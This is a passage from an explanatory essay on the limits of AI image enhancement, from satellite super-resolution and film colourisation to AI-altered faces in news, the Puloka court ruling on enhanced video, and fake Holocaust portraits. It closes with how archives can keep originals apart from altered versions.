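*Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models (2025)* uses a few real high-resolution images to mark the trustworthy parts of a sharpened picture, with a statistical guarantee. Such guarantees generally concern the error rate across many similar images, so they can't guarantee that a particular building is correct. *Self-Supervised Uncertainty Estimation For Super-Resolution of Satellite Images (2026)* learns to estimate uncertainty from bursts of noisy, low-resolution images, without needing any high-resolution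 ones.

Developers can also require a sharpened image to match the original when shrunk back to its original size. The European Space Agency (ESA) lists such a constraint among the features of its OpenSR project. The constraint prevents a model from changing the overall brightness of a field, but all 1,820 arrangements of the bright squares would satisfy it because they have the same average brightness.

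Using more measurements is a better remedy. *Beyond Pretty Pictures (2025)* combines eight Sentinel-2 captures of Hanoi. The pixel grid shifts slightly on the ground between captures, so each one can add a new equation for the same 16 unknowns. Eight equations still can't determine 16 unknowns, and buildings or crops may change between captures, but the model has to invent less detail.

Donike and colleagues say that the only conclusive proof of value would be better results in practical tasks. Li, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, tested this in 270 combinations of sharpening model, mapping program and task. In one task, programs had to find buildings in Sentinel-2 images that nine models had sharpened to 0.6 metres. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of building pixels found with the share of flagged pixels that were correct:

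| Mapping program | Original images | Best sharpened images | Real 0.6-metre images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |

Sharpening greatly improved SegFormer's results, but the other program did almost as well with the original images as with the sharpened ones. This suggests that sharpening mostly helped SegFormer use information already in the originals, which a study that used only SegFormer could have missed. Sharpening gave almost no benefit for dead trees with crowns 5 to 10 metres wide, which are smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel.

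*InfScene-SR (2026)* reports a much better result. A mapping program scored 0.755 on the paper's sharpened images and 0.758 on real ones, where 1 means the mapped areas matched perfectly. However, the program also scored 0.725 on images enlarged by ordinary interpolation, so this task needed little fine detail.

Someone measuring how much of a district is farmland can accept a few misplaced hedges, especially after checking the method against real photographs of similar land. Errors that small are unacceptable in a search for one missile launcher, because the answer may depend entirely on four of those 16 squares.

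### Colours the film never recorded

Colourising a black-and-white photograph also means recovering several numbers from one. A common formula calculates the brightness of a pixel from its red, green and blue values, each between 0 and 255:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

A bright red coat (255, 0, 0) and a dark green one (0, 130, 0) both become the same grey, about 76, when converted to greyscale. Many early photographic plates also hardly responded to red light, so they made red cloth look almost black.

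Software fills in the colours from what it learned in training. It usually gets grass right, because most grass is green, but a coat can be almost any colour. If half of the matching coats in the training pictures were red and half were green, a model trained to minimise its average error would choose the midpoint, brown. In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), the computer scientists Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and Alexei Efros addressed this by training a model to favour rarer, more vivid colours. This makes the pictures more convincing, but the colours are still guesses. When people saw a real photograph next to a colourised one, they mistook the colourised one for the original in 32 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

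A human colourist can sometimes choose colours more accurately by finding a pictured coat in a museum or looking up the regulations for a uniform. A note beside the picture can list these sources, much like the paradata for a reconstructed temple. An automatic tool gives the coat and the grass equally definite colours without explaining either choice.

Restorers who raise the frame rate of old film also have to invent images of moments the camera didn't record. If a hand-cranked camera took 16 frames a second and the restored version plays at 24, only 8 of those 24 frames match a moment the camera recorded, and software has to calculate the other 16. At 60 frames a second, which some video restorers prefer, only 4 of the 60 match.

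The best-known defence of such work is Peter Jackson's *They Shall Not Grow Old* (2018), a film made from First World War footage held by the Imperial War Museums. His team coloured the footage, smoothed its motion and used lip-readers to work out what soldiers were saying. Jackson argued that the soldiers had not seen the war in black and white. The film reached cinema and television audiences who would probably never have watched the silent reels.

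Some curators and historians dislike the results. Luke McKernan, a curator of moving images at the British Library, told *Wired* in 2020 that colourisation widens the gap between past and present. The art historian Emily Mark-FitzGerald told the magazine that it encourages people to treat photographs as a simple window onto the past. The colours on the screen may also be wrong, even though Jackson is right that the war had colours.

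Both sides make claims about viewers that they could test. Audience figures show that people watched, but not whether they then looked at the original footage or knew which parts were new. An archive could put a colourised clip and its source side by side online, count how many people open the source, and ask some of them which details the camera had recorded.

### Smiles on prisoners' faces

In April 2021 the magazine *VICE* published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who had colourised portraits from S-21, a prison in Phnom Penh. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, photographed thousands of prisoners there and killed nearly all of them. Some of the prisoners were smiling in Loughrey's versions, but readers who checked the original photographs found that they had not smiled.

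Cambodia's culture ministry demanded that the pictures be taken down and threatened legal action. *VICE* removed the article within days and said Loughrey had manipulated the photographs beyond colourisation. It is unclear whether he used AI to add the smiles, but a current image editor could add one in seconds.

In the interview, nervousness had been discussed as a possible reason why some prisoners smiled. The altered faces had thus already led people to explain behaviour in the prison on a false premise. The description "colourised" was accurate, but it made matters worse because readers could attribute anything that looked new to the added colour, and had no particular reason to suspect that the mouths had also been changed.

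The correction was possible because the Tuol Sleng Genocide Museum, on the site of the prison, preserves the original portraits, and copies were easy to find. If a family has only one print of a murdered relative and an app "improves" a scan of it, they might have nothing to compare the result with.

### Enhanced faces in the news

In September 2025, after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk, the FBI released blurry pictures of a man it wanted to identify. People online soon posted sharper versions made with AI. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one on Facebook and later added a note that it appeared to be AI-enhanced.

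In January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Social media users used AI tools to remove the mask from images of the agent, then circulated the resulting faces with a name. People then wrongly accused at least two men with that name. Later that month, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in the same city, Senator Dick Durbin displayed an AI-enhanced still from a video of the shooting in the US Senate. One of the agents in the image had no head, and Durbin's office acknowledged the mistake.

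A masked face is much harder to recover than a blurred one. A blur still limits the possible answers, but a mask hides the mouth and chin completely, so the model can draw any that suit the eyes. Even a blurred face may fit very different people. In 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, which searched for realistic faces that would match a given low-resolution picture when shrunk. It could turn a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, or 4,096 new pixels for each old one. When a user gave it a tiny picture of Barack Obama, it returned a white man's face that was consistent with the input.

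A sharpened face is risky even if investigators use it only to generate leads and check them later. Tips are useful only if the face resembles the suspect. If it doesn't, people who know the suspect may rule that person out. Showing the face to witnesses is riskier, because altered pictures can change what people remember.

### The Puloka ruling

In 2024, an American trial court considered enhanced video in detail. Joshua Puloka faced three counts of murder over a 2021 shooting outside a bar in Washington State. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, Puloka said he fired at one man in self-defence and hit two bystanders unintentionally. A witness had filmed about 10 seconds of the shooting on an iPhone.

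The video was blurred and low-resolution, so the defence hired an expert to improve it. The expert used Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, according to Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*. The improved version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original, the same ratio as in the Sentinel-2 example.

Washington courts apply the Frye test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted by the relevant experts. Film-makers widely use Topaz software, but Judge Leroy McCullough decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted it, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains. The distinction makes sense because analysts need a picture that shows what happened, and one that looks right to a film-maker may not.

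Judge McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024. Gizmodo quotes the judge's objection to its "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) quotes a further concern that the video could muddle eyewitness testimony and cause a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software.

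Excluding the AI-enhanced video harmed the defence less than it might seem. The jury could still watch the original video, which was already in evidence, as Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes. The enhanced version would have been only a convenience unless it showed more than the original, and any extra content would have come from the software.

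The decision concerned one piece of software at one time, not all enhancement, and it doesn't bind other courts because it came from a trial court. Brightening a whole video by a known amount is different because another expert can repeat the step and get the same result. An AI tool might eventually pass the same test if forensic analysts measured its errors on videos where they knew what had happened, including how often it moved a hand or invented an object.

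### Invented pictures of the Holocaust

Some supposedly historical pictures on social media are entirely invented. The Auschwitz Memorial, the museum at the former German camp in Poland, regularly posts portraits and short biographies of people deported there. In 2025 it warned that Facebook pages were copying these texts and replacing the portraits with AI-generated ones, and that some pages had invented victims. That August, the BBC traced some of the fakes to content creators in Pakistan who hoped to earn money from popular posts. Their scenes included a prisoner playing the violin and lovers meeting at a fence.

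In January 2026 German memorials and documentation centres published an open letter about such images. They asked social media companies to act against the images without waiting for complaints, label them clearly and stop their makers from earning money from them. They feared that the fakes would trivialise the crimes and lead people to doubt genuine documents.

A fake portrait of an Auschwitz victim does harm even if the person existed and the biography is accurate. About 1.1 million people died in the camp, and nearly 39,000 registration photographs of prisoners survive. The SS did not take these photographs of people it sent straight to the gas chambers, and it tried to burn the ones it had taken. For many victims, the lack of a photograph is therefore evidence of how the camp worked. An invented face hides that evidence and gives Holocaust deniers a real forgery to point to.

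Museums also use AI to let visitors question a recorded Holocaust survivor. In the project *Dimensions in Testimony*, software chooses each answer from interviews filmed in advance, so the survivor did say the words, but not in reply to that visitor. A study of the Swedish Holocaust Museum's version, summarised in Culture Unbound's *Digital Cultural Heritage, AI, and Authenticity* (2026), found tensions over its coherence, and uncertainty about AI within the institution. The journal's editors conclude that AI makes museums' authority both more important and more vulnerable. The Facebook pages exploited that authority by copying the memorial's biographies.

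Some viewers question invented pictures. *Culture Unbound* also describes a study of comments on TikTok videos from AI Nusantara, an account that posts AI images of Indonesian historical figures and places. Commenters, who are a minority of viewers, discussed the accuracy of the images and drew on both academic references and local traditions.

### Search results, stock libraries and documentaries

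A generated picture can end up among historical photographs even if nobody intended a hoax. In 2023 a Google search for "Tank Man", the protester in the famous 1989 Beijing photograph, prominently displayed an AI-generated selfie of him that someone had made as an imaginary scene.

Stock libraries, which license pictures to publishers, can spread images in a similar way. In late 2023 Adobe Stock was selling AI-generated images of the war between Israel and Hamas. It labelled them as AI-generated on its own pages, but some small websites published them without saying so. A historian who finds such a picture on a news site in twenty years may have no sign that it came from a stock library.

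Documentaries are harder to check because viewers rarely see the source material. In April 2024 the website Futurism pointed out distorted hands and objects in photographs of Jennifer Pan, the subject of the Netflix film *What Jennifer Did*. Jeremy Grimaldi, an executive producer, replied that the photographs were real and that the film-makers had changed only the background, to protect whoever had supplied them. Protecting a source is a good reason to alter a picture, but the film-makers could have disclosed the change on screen without putting the source at greater risk.

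These cases show how generated or altered pictures get past the people who might have stopped them, but not how often this happens. Journalists write about fakes that somebody noticed, and they prefer famous subjects. A dull invented street scene in a local archive may never attract attention, and neither may thousands of careful restorations.

To estimate how common generated pictures are in an archive, researchers would have to choose pictures at random and trace where each one came from. If they traced 300 and found no generated ones, they could be about 95 percent confident that the share was below 1 percent. They would need purchase records, negatives or the photographers' own files rather than a detector, because a detector's mistakes could easily outnumber the generated pictures.

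### Keeping the original apart

The Archival Producers Alliance, a group of professionals who find historical material for documentaries, published voluntary guidelines on generative AI in September 2024. It asks film-makers to consider original sources first and to treat generated scenes with as much care as re-enactments. It also asks production teams to keep a list of all generated material, as they already do for archive footage, and to record how they made it. They should tell the audience what is generated, for example with on-screen text, a distinctive visual style or a note in the credits, though people who see only a clip of the film may miss a note in the credits.

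The list is essential because no one can reliably reconstruct it from the finished film. *Hybrid Cinematography* (Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) notes that when software changes a camera's movement after filming, nothing in the output distinguishes the recorded parts from the invented ones. The paper's own system therefore compares the footage with the planned shot before generating anything. It marks surfaces the camera did not record, areas it recorded too coarsely, and moments of a performance it missed. Film-makers can then film the missing parts while the set is still standing.

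An archivist can't reshoot footage from 1917 but could save the same kind of map with a restored reel, showing which areas and frames the software generated. The restoration process itself would have to produce the map, because the finished picture is seamless and a later viewer couldn't see which parts were added.

Film archives already have a rule that suits AI-altered pictures. Under the code of ethics that the International Federation of Film Archives adopted in 1998, members must not change or distort the nature of original material when they restore it, and must record debatable decisions for researchers. An archive that applied this to AI would leave the original scan untouched and give the sharpened or coloured version its own catalogue number. The two entries would link to each other, and the new one would list the software, its settings and the date. A search page could show the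 original first, so that a picture editor in a hurry doesn't download the altered version by mistake.

Original photographs may also contain inventions. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025) reproduces a picture from the National Library of Australia of Australian soldiers at the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917. The photographer, Frank Hurley, had doctored the sky. The false sky shows how an official photographer wanted people at home to see the war, so the library should keep it and explain it in the catalogue, even though an archivist could now use an image editor to replace it with a more plausible one.
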